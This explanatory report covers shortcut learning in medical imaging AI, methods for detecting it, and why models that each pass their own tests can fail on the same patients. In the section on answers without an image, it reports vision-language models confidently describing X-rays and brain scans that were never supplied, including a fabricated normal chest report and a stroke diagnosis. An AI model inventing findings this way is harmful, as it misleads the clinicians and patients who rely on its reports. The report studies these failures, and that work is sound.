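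But as with the networks trained to identify hospitals, this success does not show that a diagnostic model uses the cue. In the hip study, age and sex were both readable from the films, and fracture patients were older, so matching for age and sex raised the mean age in the test set from 67 to 75. Matching lowered the fracture model's AUC only from 0.77 to 0.76, a difference well within chance, so the model's performance hardly depended on these cues even though they would have helped.

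A model that uses a patient's age is not necessarily taking a shortcut in the same sense as one that uses a metal marker, because old age makes hip fractures more likely in every hospital. Using age helps if the doctor wants an estimate of overall risk, but a doctor who wants to know what a particular X-ray shows gains little from a score that partly reflects the patient's age.

### Eating habits from a knee X-ray

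Lungs also contain real signs of pneumonia, so it is difficult to say how much of a pneumonia model's accuracy comes from shortcuts. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, got around this difficulty by choosing targets that an X-ray should not reveal. They trained networks that predicted from knee X-rays, with better than chance accuracy, whether patients avoided refried beans or beer.

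The knee X-rays probably reveal things such as the patient's sex or the clinic that took them. Eating habits differ between those groups, so the network can use these clues to predict who eats beans. The experiment therefore weakens a common argument in medical imaging research, that if a network can predict a new trait from an image, the trait is visible there. Researchers would first need to check how well the patient's background and the clinic alone predict the trait.

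### Real biology, but the wrong kind

Cancer researchers have faced the same question with a cue that reflects real biology. Pathologists examine thin slices of a tumour under a microscope, and laboratories run separate tests for biomarkers, such as mutations in the BRAF gene, that help doctors choose a treatment. Several groups have trained networks to predict these biomarkers from the microscope images because that would be faster and cheaper than testing.

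*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 press release from the University of Warwick, describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. In one example, BRAF mutations often occur in the same tumours as microsatellite instability, a condition in which faulty DNA repair lets short repeated stretches of DNA change length. A network can therefore predict the mutation by recognising the instability, but it will be wrong about tumours that have only one of the two.

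The researchers checked for this by testing the models within narrower groups of patients, such as those whose tumours had microsatellite instability. Everyone in such a group has the cue, so a model can't use it to tell patients with the mutation from those without. According to the release, which gives no figures, accuracy fell substantially. But a narrower group can also be harder to sort for other reasons. If its tumours look more alike, for example, even a model that uses only legitimate signs will do worse.

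The second check compared the networks with information that pathologists already record. For some prediction tasks, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while tumour grade alone, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, gave about 75%. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, notes that the networks may therefore be detecting grade more than the specific biomarker. On those tasks, the networks improved on grade alone by about five percentage points, much less than their accuracy scores imply.

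*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review from the same period, is more optimistic. It covers 110 studies up to March 2026 and concludes that ordinary microscope images contain molecular information that networks can extract. The two findings are compatible. Microsatellite instability may be easy to detect on a slide, and a network may then use it to predict BRAF with fair accuracy. That accuracy alone can't show whether BRAF itself visibly affects the tissue.

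### Answers without an image

The networks described so far take an image and return a score. Words in the image could mislead them, as with Zech's "PORTABLE" label. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer, so it can also use cues in the question. Researchers can test for these cues by leaving the image out.

In the preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, such as what type of fracture is visible on a chest X-ray. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, they confidently described the missing image, which the researchers call a mirage, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time.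 GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report without an X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan.

The models noticed the missing image more often when people used the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, but a line stating that there was one attachment was enough to remove this advantage. A hospital's software might well send such a line even when the image failed to upload.

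Another failure, besides inventing an image, is scoring well without one. The researchers tested four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. Part of that is luck, because one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy could therefore keep 71% of it by guessing.

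The two other medical benchmarks offer five options per question, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows three models' accuracy on both benchmarks. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 medical questions) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
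| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (1,042 microscopy questions) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

All the scores without images are well above 20%, so the text gives away many answers. But the table does not support the preprint's strongest claim, that the accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added 39.9 percentage points on the first benchmark and 36.7 on the second, more than the text alone provided. This conflict may arise because the counts without images come from a later step of the study, possibly a separate run.

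The last column also needs careful interpretation. Removing every question that any model answered correctly without the image left only 26% of the first benchmark and 23% of the second. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), so a good part of the removal could be due to chance. The remaining questions also include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures of a model's visual ability.

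Answering a question without the image is not always a shortcut. A question about treatment, for example, may describe the patient's symptoms, which a doctor would also use.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small model that could not process images on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the large models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions with the same patterns, so the comparison is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better. But it does show that so many answers can be worked out from the wording of the benchmark that a high score is no evidence that a model has read the X-ray.

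A common way to find benchmark questions that a model can answer from text alone is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when it received the same questions without being told the image was missing. Developers who screen a benchmark this way will therefore miss some of the questions they are trying to remove.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on how these models are trained. Developers usually build them on a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. If the question alone makes the answer fairly predictable, a model that ignores the image already has a low error, so training does little to make it learn from the image. As with other shortcuts, more data with the same patterns does not help. The October 2026 paper also found that the image improved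 accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten domains.

When the image is present, it is harder to tell whether a model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison as indirect evidence, since a model could give the same answer both times but base it on the film in one case and on the question in the other. Tests without images also can't show what a model does when the text and the image conflict, for example when a referral note mentions pneumonia but the film is clear. To find out whether a model relies more on the text than on the image, researchers would have to give it both and change one of them.

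### Which cues a new hospital would expose

In each of these cases, the overall score made the model seem better at recognising the disease than it was. The usual remedy is to test the model at another hospital, but this exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the diagnosis does not hold there. The markers on the COVID-19 films are the clearest example of a shortcut this test would expose, because their style depended on which collection a film came from. The test would probably also expose reliance on a particular scanner, since other hospitals own different machines and use them for different patients.

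Testing a model at another hospital can fail to reveal that it relies on chest drains, and probably also that it relies on urgent orders for suspected fractures. A link between two tumour characteristics can also persist from one hospital to the next if their patients have similar cancers. The test may or may not reveal reliance on surgical ink, depending on whether local doctors mark moles before or after photographing them.

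For the cues that persist, the informative comparisons were between patients with and without drains, among tumours that all had microsatellite instability, and between fracture patients and others matched for how the hospital had handled them. These comparisons don't require a second hospital, but somebody has to suspect the cue and record it for each patient.

The distinction also matters for groups of models, because a cue specific to one data collection can mislead only the models trained on it. But two companies that share no data could both train on films in which chest drains are common, and both products might pass an external test.

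## How can one tell whether a single model uses a shortcut?

A model uses a shortcut only if its answers depend on the cue, and few tests can show that. Most show something weaker, such as that the cue was available in the training data or that the model encodes it. These weaker tests are still useful because they take less work and help investigators decide which cues to examine closely.

### Auditing the data before training

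Developers can audit their data before they train any diagnostic model. G-AUDIT, a method for this from Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks the recorded attributes by utility and detectability, the two conditions for a shortcut. The preprint dates from 2025, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) announced the published version.

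The method works on text and tables as well as images. In a dataset of 5,201 passages from medical records, the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of stigmatising language, the clinical specialty revealed more about the label than race or sex did, though those were the more obvious concerns. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes there were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, which may reflect a ward's routines as much as the patient's condition.

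Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much a cue could lower a model's AUC. They created an artificial cue, controlled how closely it followed the label, and measured the drop. For cues as useful as the year and size of the skin-lesion images, AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. A real model might rely on those cues less, or not at all, so a high rank marks a cue only as a possible shortcut. Highly ranked cues still seem worth investigating, because *Data AUDIT*, which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that in experiments with hundreds of trained models, the screening reliably picked out artefacts almost too faint to see.

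The audit can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the audit would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but researchers first had to label the drains by hand in both collections used to study them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, which use different cameras. The cancer clinic also often puts a ruler in the picture. The audit might detect the camera difference from image size, but it would miss the ruler unless the dataset listed it.

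### Testing at another hospital

An external test runs a finished model on data from new sources, and a large drop in its score is a warning that it may use a shortcut. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 X-rays came from a German medical school and the others from NIH. The researchers cropped them to the lungs to remove dates and letters near the edges. The AUC was 1.00 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.38 on X-rays from elsewhere.

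An AUC of 0.38 is more informative than 0.5, which a network that had learned nothing useful would get by ranking pairs at random. This network ranked most pairs the wrong way round, so whatever it had learned to associate with COVID-19 was apparently more common in the new pneumonia films. When both kinds of film came from the Valencia region of Spain, the AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones.

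Passing an external test is harder to interpret. The network trained on Spanish films correctly identified 88% of the COVID-19 films from Arkansas, and the one trained on German and NIH films identified 68%. Ben Ahmed and colleagues say some confounders may carry over from one source to another, which would let a model pass because its shortcut also works at the new hospital. The Arkansas collection contains only COVID-19 patients, so a network that called every film COVID-19 would score 100%. The Spanish-trained network could have scored higher because it called films COVID-19 more readily, or because it had learned more real signs of the disease.

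Chest drains are a better example of a cue that carries over to a new hospital. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH films. The overall AUC fell from 0.81 on CheXpert to 0.74 on the NIH films, a drop that would not by itself reveal a shortcut. But on the NIH films, the AUC was 0.81 when the collapsed lungs had drains and 0.66 when they did not, a gap about twice as wide as the one on CheXpert.

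Developers can also raise a model's score on external data without fixing the underlying problem. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained their first network further on 80 COVID-19 X-rays from Spain and 80 pneumonia X-rays from CheXpert, and its accuracy on those sources improved. Each new source again supplied only one of the two diagnoses, so the network could have learned to recognise the sources instead of the disease. Heat maps did not show which it had learned.

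### Estimating the external score without external data

Many developers have no films from a second hospital. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how a model would perform there.

They first train a network normally and measure its internal AUC. Then they shuffle the pixels within each image at random and train a second network of the same design on the scrambled images. Shuffling destroys the anatomy but leaves the number of dark and bright pixels unchanged. If the second network still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using overall brightness and contrast, which depend partly on the scanner and its settings. The researchers subtract whatever the second network achieves above chance:

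Estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

They applied the same idea to CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and text, with data from 207,487 patients in 13 datasets. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC on shuffled data | Estimated external AUC | Measured external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (tested on CheXpert) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
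| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (tested on MIMIC-CXR) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate was closer than the internal AUC in 8 of the 11 pairings of a training set with an external one. It was less accurate than the internal AUC for CheXpert, where performance barely dropped at other hospitals.

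The largest miss, on heart tracings, shows a weakness in the method's assumption that everything that survives shuffling is a shortcut. Shuffling a heart tracing keeps its voltages, and a thickened heart muscle, one of the conditions in this test, often produces unusually high voltages. The results are consistent with this explanation, since a network trained on shuffled tracings still scored 0.60 on shuffled tracings from another source, while the equivalent score for the other kinds of data stayed close to 0.5.

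Shuffling also destroys some of the best-known shortcuts. A chest drain is recognisable by its shape, so a model could depend heavily on drains with little sign of it in the shuffled test. The subtraction also assumes that the normal network relies on brightness as much as the second network, which had nothing else to learn from. The method is reasonable for discounting an internal score when no outside films exist, but it can't identify a shortcut or rule one out.

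### Splitting the score by the cue

If investigators suspect a particular cue, they can calculate the score separately for patients with and without it. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of whom already have a drain, and 100 healthy patients without drains. AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, which makes 10,000 pairs.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Pairs with a healthy patient | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
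|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with a drain | 8,000 | 7,600 | 0.95 |
| 20 without a drain | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| All 100 | 10,000 | 8,800 | 0.88 |

Despite its overall AUC of 0.88, the model is only slightly better than chance for patients who have not yet been treated. The overall AUC also depends on how many of the sick patients have drains. If half of them did, the same model would score 0.775. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used 150 collapsed lungs with drains and 150 without, and their overall AUC of 0.81 is halfway between the AUCs for the two groups, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

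A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the model uses the drain, since the drained lungs may have collapsed further and be easier to recognise. In a real ward, some patients still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded, and a model that relies on drains would wrongly flag them. A test set without such patients can't reveal these false alarms, and none of the 300 films without pneumothorax in that experiment showed a drain.

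*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses drain labels for NIH films both with and without pneumothorax to test a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a gap of only 0.028.

The small gap is not very reassuring, because the drain labels were poor. Software had assigned them for the films without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups and can make a real gap look smaller. According to the labels, 63% of the pneumothorax films and 46% of the others had drains, so predicting pneumothorax from the drain alone would give an AUC of about 0.59 on this test set. Even a model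 that used the drain could not have gained much from it there.

Published evaluations seldom split scores even by attributes that hospitals record routinely. The Dutch article *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld*, from ICT&health, describes a review of 545 validation studies of commercial imaging products. Only 77, about 14%, reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for any group defined by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. In studies of tuberculosis detectors, 67% of the datasets risked having too few patients for a reliable analysis by sex. Splitting scores by drain or scanner also requires enough patients, as well as labels that hospitals may never have collected.

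### Covering the part that matters

Investigators can also look for shortcuts without naming a cue in advance. If a network still recognises a lung disease after they cover the lungs, it must be using something else in the image.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They made four altered versions of each X-ray. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle covering both lungs, and the other two kept only the outlined lungs or only the rectangle. They trained networks on each altered version and on the full X-rays, then tested each network on all five versions.

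For pleural effusion, the network trained on full films had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the outlined lungs remained. The network may appear to ignore the lungs only because of how they were outlined. The fluid of an effusion lies around the lung, so a mask that follows the lung closely can exclude much of the fluid. With the whole rectangle visible, the AUC rose to 0.91.

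Blacking out the rectangle hides more of the disease, but networks trained on those films still did well, with a lowest AUC of 0.74, for pneumonia. This is good evidence that the collection contains cues outside the lungs. It is weaker evidence that a model trained on full films uses those cues, because a network trained without the lungs can only learn from the rest of the image.

Sourget and colleagues also tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from such photographs by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The networks' AUC was 0.78 when only the disc was visible, 0.58 when the disc was covered along its outline, and 0.44 when a rectangle covered it. These results are close to what one would expect from networks that don't use a shortcut outside the disc.

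But masking part of an image to remove one cue can introduce another. When the researchers enlarged the masks for only the healthy or only the glaucoma images, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only network to 1.0. The network was sensitive to the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

### Reading a cue from inside the model

To find out whether a model encodes a cue, an investigator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the model's internal representation, leaving the model itself unchanged. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, with networks they had trained to detect pleural effusion on NIH chest X-rays. A probe predicted the patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing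 the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion networks had therefore encoded some information about age.

Patients with an effusion tend to be a little older, so a probe might infer age partly from the effusion itself. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, therefore look for information about the cue that remains once the diagnosis is known. In the notation of information theory, with E for the internal representation, A for the patient attribute and Y for the diagnosis, they look for

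I(E; A | Y) > 0

One research group's software combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. Thirteen need only the model's internal representations of the data, so an outsider who has those can audit the model without any other access to its workings. The researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial data, some of which contained no shortcut. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also missed a weak shortcut that only five had detected.

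Removing the three unreliable detectors weakens the evidence from real chest X-rays. Across seven models applied to CheXpert films, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex, but only three to five of the remaining ten did. On MIMIC-CXR, two or three of the ten flagged it. Cajas and colleagues conclude that demographic information is detectable in both collections, which agrees with earlier work on race and sex, but their toolkit does not yet give a dependable yes-or-no answer.

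Pedersen and colleagues used probes to track how a diagnosis develops inside MedCLIP. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each to predict the disease. In previous experiments with artificial cues, other researchers had found that cues confined to one spot affected a network's confidence in its later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected it earlier. Drains are also confined to one area, so they should affect the later layers, and the confidence curves for pneumothorax did separate only from the 13th of 16 blocks onwards.

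This is weak evidence of a shortcut. A network might also recognise the edge of a collapsed lung in its later layers, and confidence rose even for pneumothorax films without drains. Among films without pneumothorax, confidence was higher when there was a drain, but confidence was measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so the network could have been more confident either that those patients were ill or that they were healthy. The early rise that might have indicated scanner noise came from a test set with only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two scanner makes.

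Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses what it encodes. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to detect effusion on two altered versions of the NIH data. In the biased version, they removed patients until those with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without. In the balanced version, they removed the link between age and effusion. They then compared networks from both sets that encoded age equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so the probe results alone could not distinguish the two groups. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on biased data, and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data.

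### Changing the cue and watching the answer

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue in an image and leave everything else the same. DeGrave's team swapped laterality markers between films, and other researchers added scale bars to photographs of moles. If the model's answer changes, it uses the cue, at least on that image.

The edit should change only the suspected cue. Digitally erasing a drain can leave a smudge unlike anything in the training data, and the smudge itself might change the model's answer. DeGrave's random patches controlled for this kind of disturbance. Image generators can now make more realistic edits, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues caution that it is unclear which medical concepts a general-purpose generator can represent. Investigators also need to edit many images before they can say how often the cue changes a diagnosis, because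 a cue that would change the diagnosis in a borderline case may have little effect when the model's predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1.

A patient's age is hard to edit out of an X-ray, so Brown and colleagues instead change how strongly the network encodes it, a method they call shortcut testing. They give the diagnostic network a second output that predicts age, and train the shared part of the network to make that prediction better or worse. They train five networks at each of 25 settings, which gives 125 networks that range from weak to strong encoding of age. They then measure each network's unfairness, meaning how much its rates of correct and false alarms vary with age. If unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding, they conclude that the networks use a shortcut.

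The table shows the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. A value of 1 would mean that every increase in encoding came with an increase in unfairness, and 0 would mean no relationship. For age, the original paper correlates unfairness with the probe's error, which is large when the encoding is weak, so the table reverses the paper's signs.

| Task and training data | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p-value |
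|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original NIH data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, skin images | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test worked as it should for effusion. Strengthening the link between age and disease in the data strengthened the correlation, and removing the link made the correlation disappear. For enlarged hearts, the method also produced networks that were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the information about race had not been improving accuracy much.

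Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Weakening the encoding did not reliably make the network fairer, so Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness had some cause other than the shortcut many people would have assumed. That conclusion may be a little too firm. The correlation was 0.18 for acne and 0.22 for the original effusion data, but only the effusion result counts as a shortcut because only it passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

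Shortcut testing requires retraining the network many times, so it tests a design and a dataset, and a hospital can't apply it to a finished product from a company. It counts an effect of age as a shortcut only if the effect makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. A network that becomes more accurate by inferring age can therefore pass, which is sensible for a risk estimate but less so for a program that is supposed to report what an X-ray shows.

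### Finding where the cue is

Heat maps are probably the most familiar check, because they produce a picture that a doctor can look at. If a heat map highlights a metal marker, editing the image can then confirm whether the marker affects the model's prediction. Heat maps are less reliable on their own, because somebody has to look at them one image at a time and judge whether the highlighted area makes medical sense. That works for a marker but not for a cue that people can't see. For example, networks can read a patient's race from medical images, but experts can't see the signs the networks use, so nobody would know which area of a heat map to look for.

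*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that tests for a shortcut by comparing heat maps from three networks. The first is the diagnostic network under test. The second learns the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes, and the third learns to predict sex. The researchers divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their importance to each network, and combine the rankings over the whole test set. If the network under test relies on sex, its ranking should be closer to the sex predictor's than the second network's ranking is.

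The two rankings might also be similar for innocent reasons, for example because the centre of the image matters for most tasks. A partial correlation allows for this by removing the similarity that both share with the balanced network. In its standard form, with T for the tested network, S for the sex predictor and B for the balanced network, it is:

r(T, S given B) = [r(T, S) − r(T, B) × r(S, B)] / √[(1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(S, B)²)]

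Suppose the tested network's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the sex predictor's and at 0.8 with the balanced network's, and those two correlate at 0.75 with each other. The numerator is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75, which is zero. The tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's only because both resemble the balanced network's.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with effusion, brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and photographs of faces. The correlations varied with how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the label, and they helped to distinguish cues confined to one area from those spread over the image. But this evidence is still correlational, because two networks can use different features of the same region. The method also needs a label for the suspected attribute and enough data to train two more networks, and its results depend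 on the quality of the heat maps.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these methods require someone to suspect the cue first. Masking, pixel shuffling and external tests are partial exceptions, but they don't identify the cue they expose. A model can pass every test its developers thought of and still depend on a cue they never recorded.

The experiments also examine each model separately. A hospital could compare two pneumothorax detectors' scores for patients with and without a chest drain and find the same modest gap in both detectors. It would still not know whether they miss the same untreated patients or different ones, because finding out requires comparing their answers patient by patient.

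In these tests, the input is always a film, a photograph or a record, with no answer from another model attached. A treatment program that receives an X-ray model's diagnosis could use it as a cue, much as a vision-language model uses the wording of a question. Investigators could test for this as they would for reliance on a metal marker, by changing the diagnosis and keeping the rest of the patient's file the same.

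## Why can models that each pass their tests fail together?

A hospital might buy a second pneumothorax detector to catch the first one's mistakes. This works only if the two detectors miss different patients, and the hospital can't tell this from their separate test scores.

### What separate error rates leave open

Suppose k models answer the same question about the same patients, and model i is wrong about a share pᵢ of them. A joint failure is a patient about whom every model is wrong. Joint failures can't be more common than the errors of the most accurate model, because each of them is also one of that model's errors. They also have a lower limit. The shares of patients whom the models get right add up to k − (p₁ + … + pₖ), so at most that share of patients receives at least one right answer. The rest must be joint failures. Together, these limits are:

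max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint failure ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

For accurate models, the lower limit is zero. Three models that are each wrong on 10% of patients could never all fail on the same patient, or they could all fail on the same 10%. The table shows five ways their errors could be distributed and the result of a majority vote in each case.

| How the errors fall | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
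|---|---|---|
| On three separate groups of patients | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| In pairs, on three separate groups of 5% | 0% | 15% |
| On the same patients | 10% | 10% |
| Together on 8% of patients, independently on the rest | 8.0% | 8.1% |

In all five rows, each model is right about 90% of patients, so testing the models separately would give the same accuracy every time.

If the errors are independent, all three models are wrong about 0.1³, or 0.1%, of patients, and at least two are wrong about 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. This low rate is the usual argument for a majority vote. But in the third row, models A and B are wrong about one 5% group of patients, A and C about another, and B and C about a third. The majority is then wrong about 15% of patients, compared with 10% for any one model. This is the highest possible rate, because the three models make 30 errors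 per 100 patients and at least two must be wrong about the same patient for the vote to be wrong. A hospital that counted only the patients all three models got wrong would miss these failures, since one model is always right.

In the last row, the models share a shortcut. For example, 8% of patients might have a chest drain but no longer have a collapsed lung, and all three models mistake the drain for the disease. Each model is also wrong about 2.2% of the remaining patients, so its total error rate is 10%. Voting removes most of these scattered errors, but it can't correct the errors on the 8% because all three models are wrong about the same patients.

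*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studies votes among programs written by AI and measures the improvement from a vote as a share of the improvement expected if errors were independent. In the hospital's case, a vote with independent errors would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, a drop of 7.2 percentage points. With the shared shortcut, the drop is 1.9 points, about 26% of what the hospital might have expected.

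### The homogenization ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far a group departs from independence. Their main example was a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use similar software. They call a joint failure a systemic failure, and they divide its observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce:

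homogenization ratio = observed joint failure / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

A ratio of 1 is expected if the models fail independently, and a ratio of 0 means that the models never all fail on the same patient. The ratios for the five rows of the table are 0, 1, 0, 100 and 80.

The highest possible ratio depends on the models' error rates. Two models that are each wrong on half of patients can have a ratio of at most 2, which occurs when they are wrong on the same half. Three models with 10% error rates can reach 100, and three with 1% error rates can reach 10,000. Joint failures can be rare even when the ratio is high. If three models with 1% error rates have a ratio of 100, they all fail together on one patient in 10,000. A hospital would need both the ratio and the rate of joint failure to judge how much harm to expect.

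### Do shared data and shared base models raise it?

Bommasani and colleagues expected models with shared components to fail the same people more often. None of their experiments used medical data. In the first set of experiments, several models made different predictions about the same people. For example, using data on 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether the loan was good or bad and another whether it exceeded a certain amount. Using American census data, one model predicted a person's employment, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third their health insurance.

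The researchers trained each group of models in two ways, with all the models learning from the same sample of people or with each learning from a separate sample of the same size from the same source. They repeated this with four types of model and averaged each result over 25 runs. Sharing the sample generally raised the homogenization ratio, but the error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

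In some runs, though, the separate samples produced the higher ratio. Joint failures are rare, so a few people can change the result. The comparison is also a weak test for shortcuts, because even the separate samples came from the same source. Two networks trained on different films from one hospital would both be trained on images containing that hospital's markers. The experiment shows an effect of sharing the same records, but it can't show how much of what two models have in common is due to their records coming from the same place.

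In the census results, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but consistently higher for individuals. Checking whether several models all do worse for the same group of patients could therefore miss individuals whom they all fail.

The second set of experiments tested the effect of sharing a foundation model. Using photographs of celebrities, the researchers trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They trained these pairs from scratch, by adding a simple classifier to the unchanged foundation model CLIP, or by adjusting all of CLIP's parameters. The models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, although the researchers had expected them to have the fewest because they shared no base model.

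Bommasani and colleagues suspect that models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing the same. If so, a shared foundation model could sometimes make medical products' errors less alike by making each product less dependent on the same small public collection of films, though this is still a conjecture. Among the models built on CLIP, those that left it unchanged had more joint failures than those that adjusted it, as the researchers had predicted.

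The researchers found a similar pattern in text models built on the foundation model RoBERTa, though they could compare only groups, not individuals, because those tasks used unrelated texts. One adaptation method left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, yet its ratio was about the same as when all of them could change. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to shared failures. If a hospital learns that two products have the same base model, it has a reason to compare their errors but can't assume that the errors coincide.

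### When a better common algorithm makes decisions worse

Bommasani's experiments concern the people the models fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy an algorithm's ranking. The human rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other, while firms that buy the algorithm receive the same ranking. The theorem needs two conditions:

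- When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either ranking is on average better than the person in its second place.
- A firm that chooses second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

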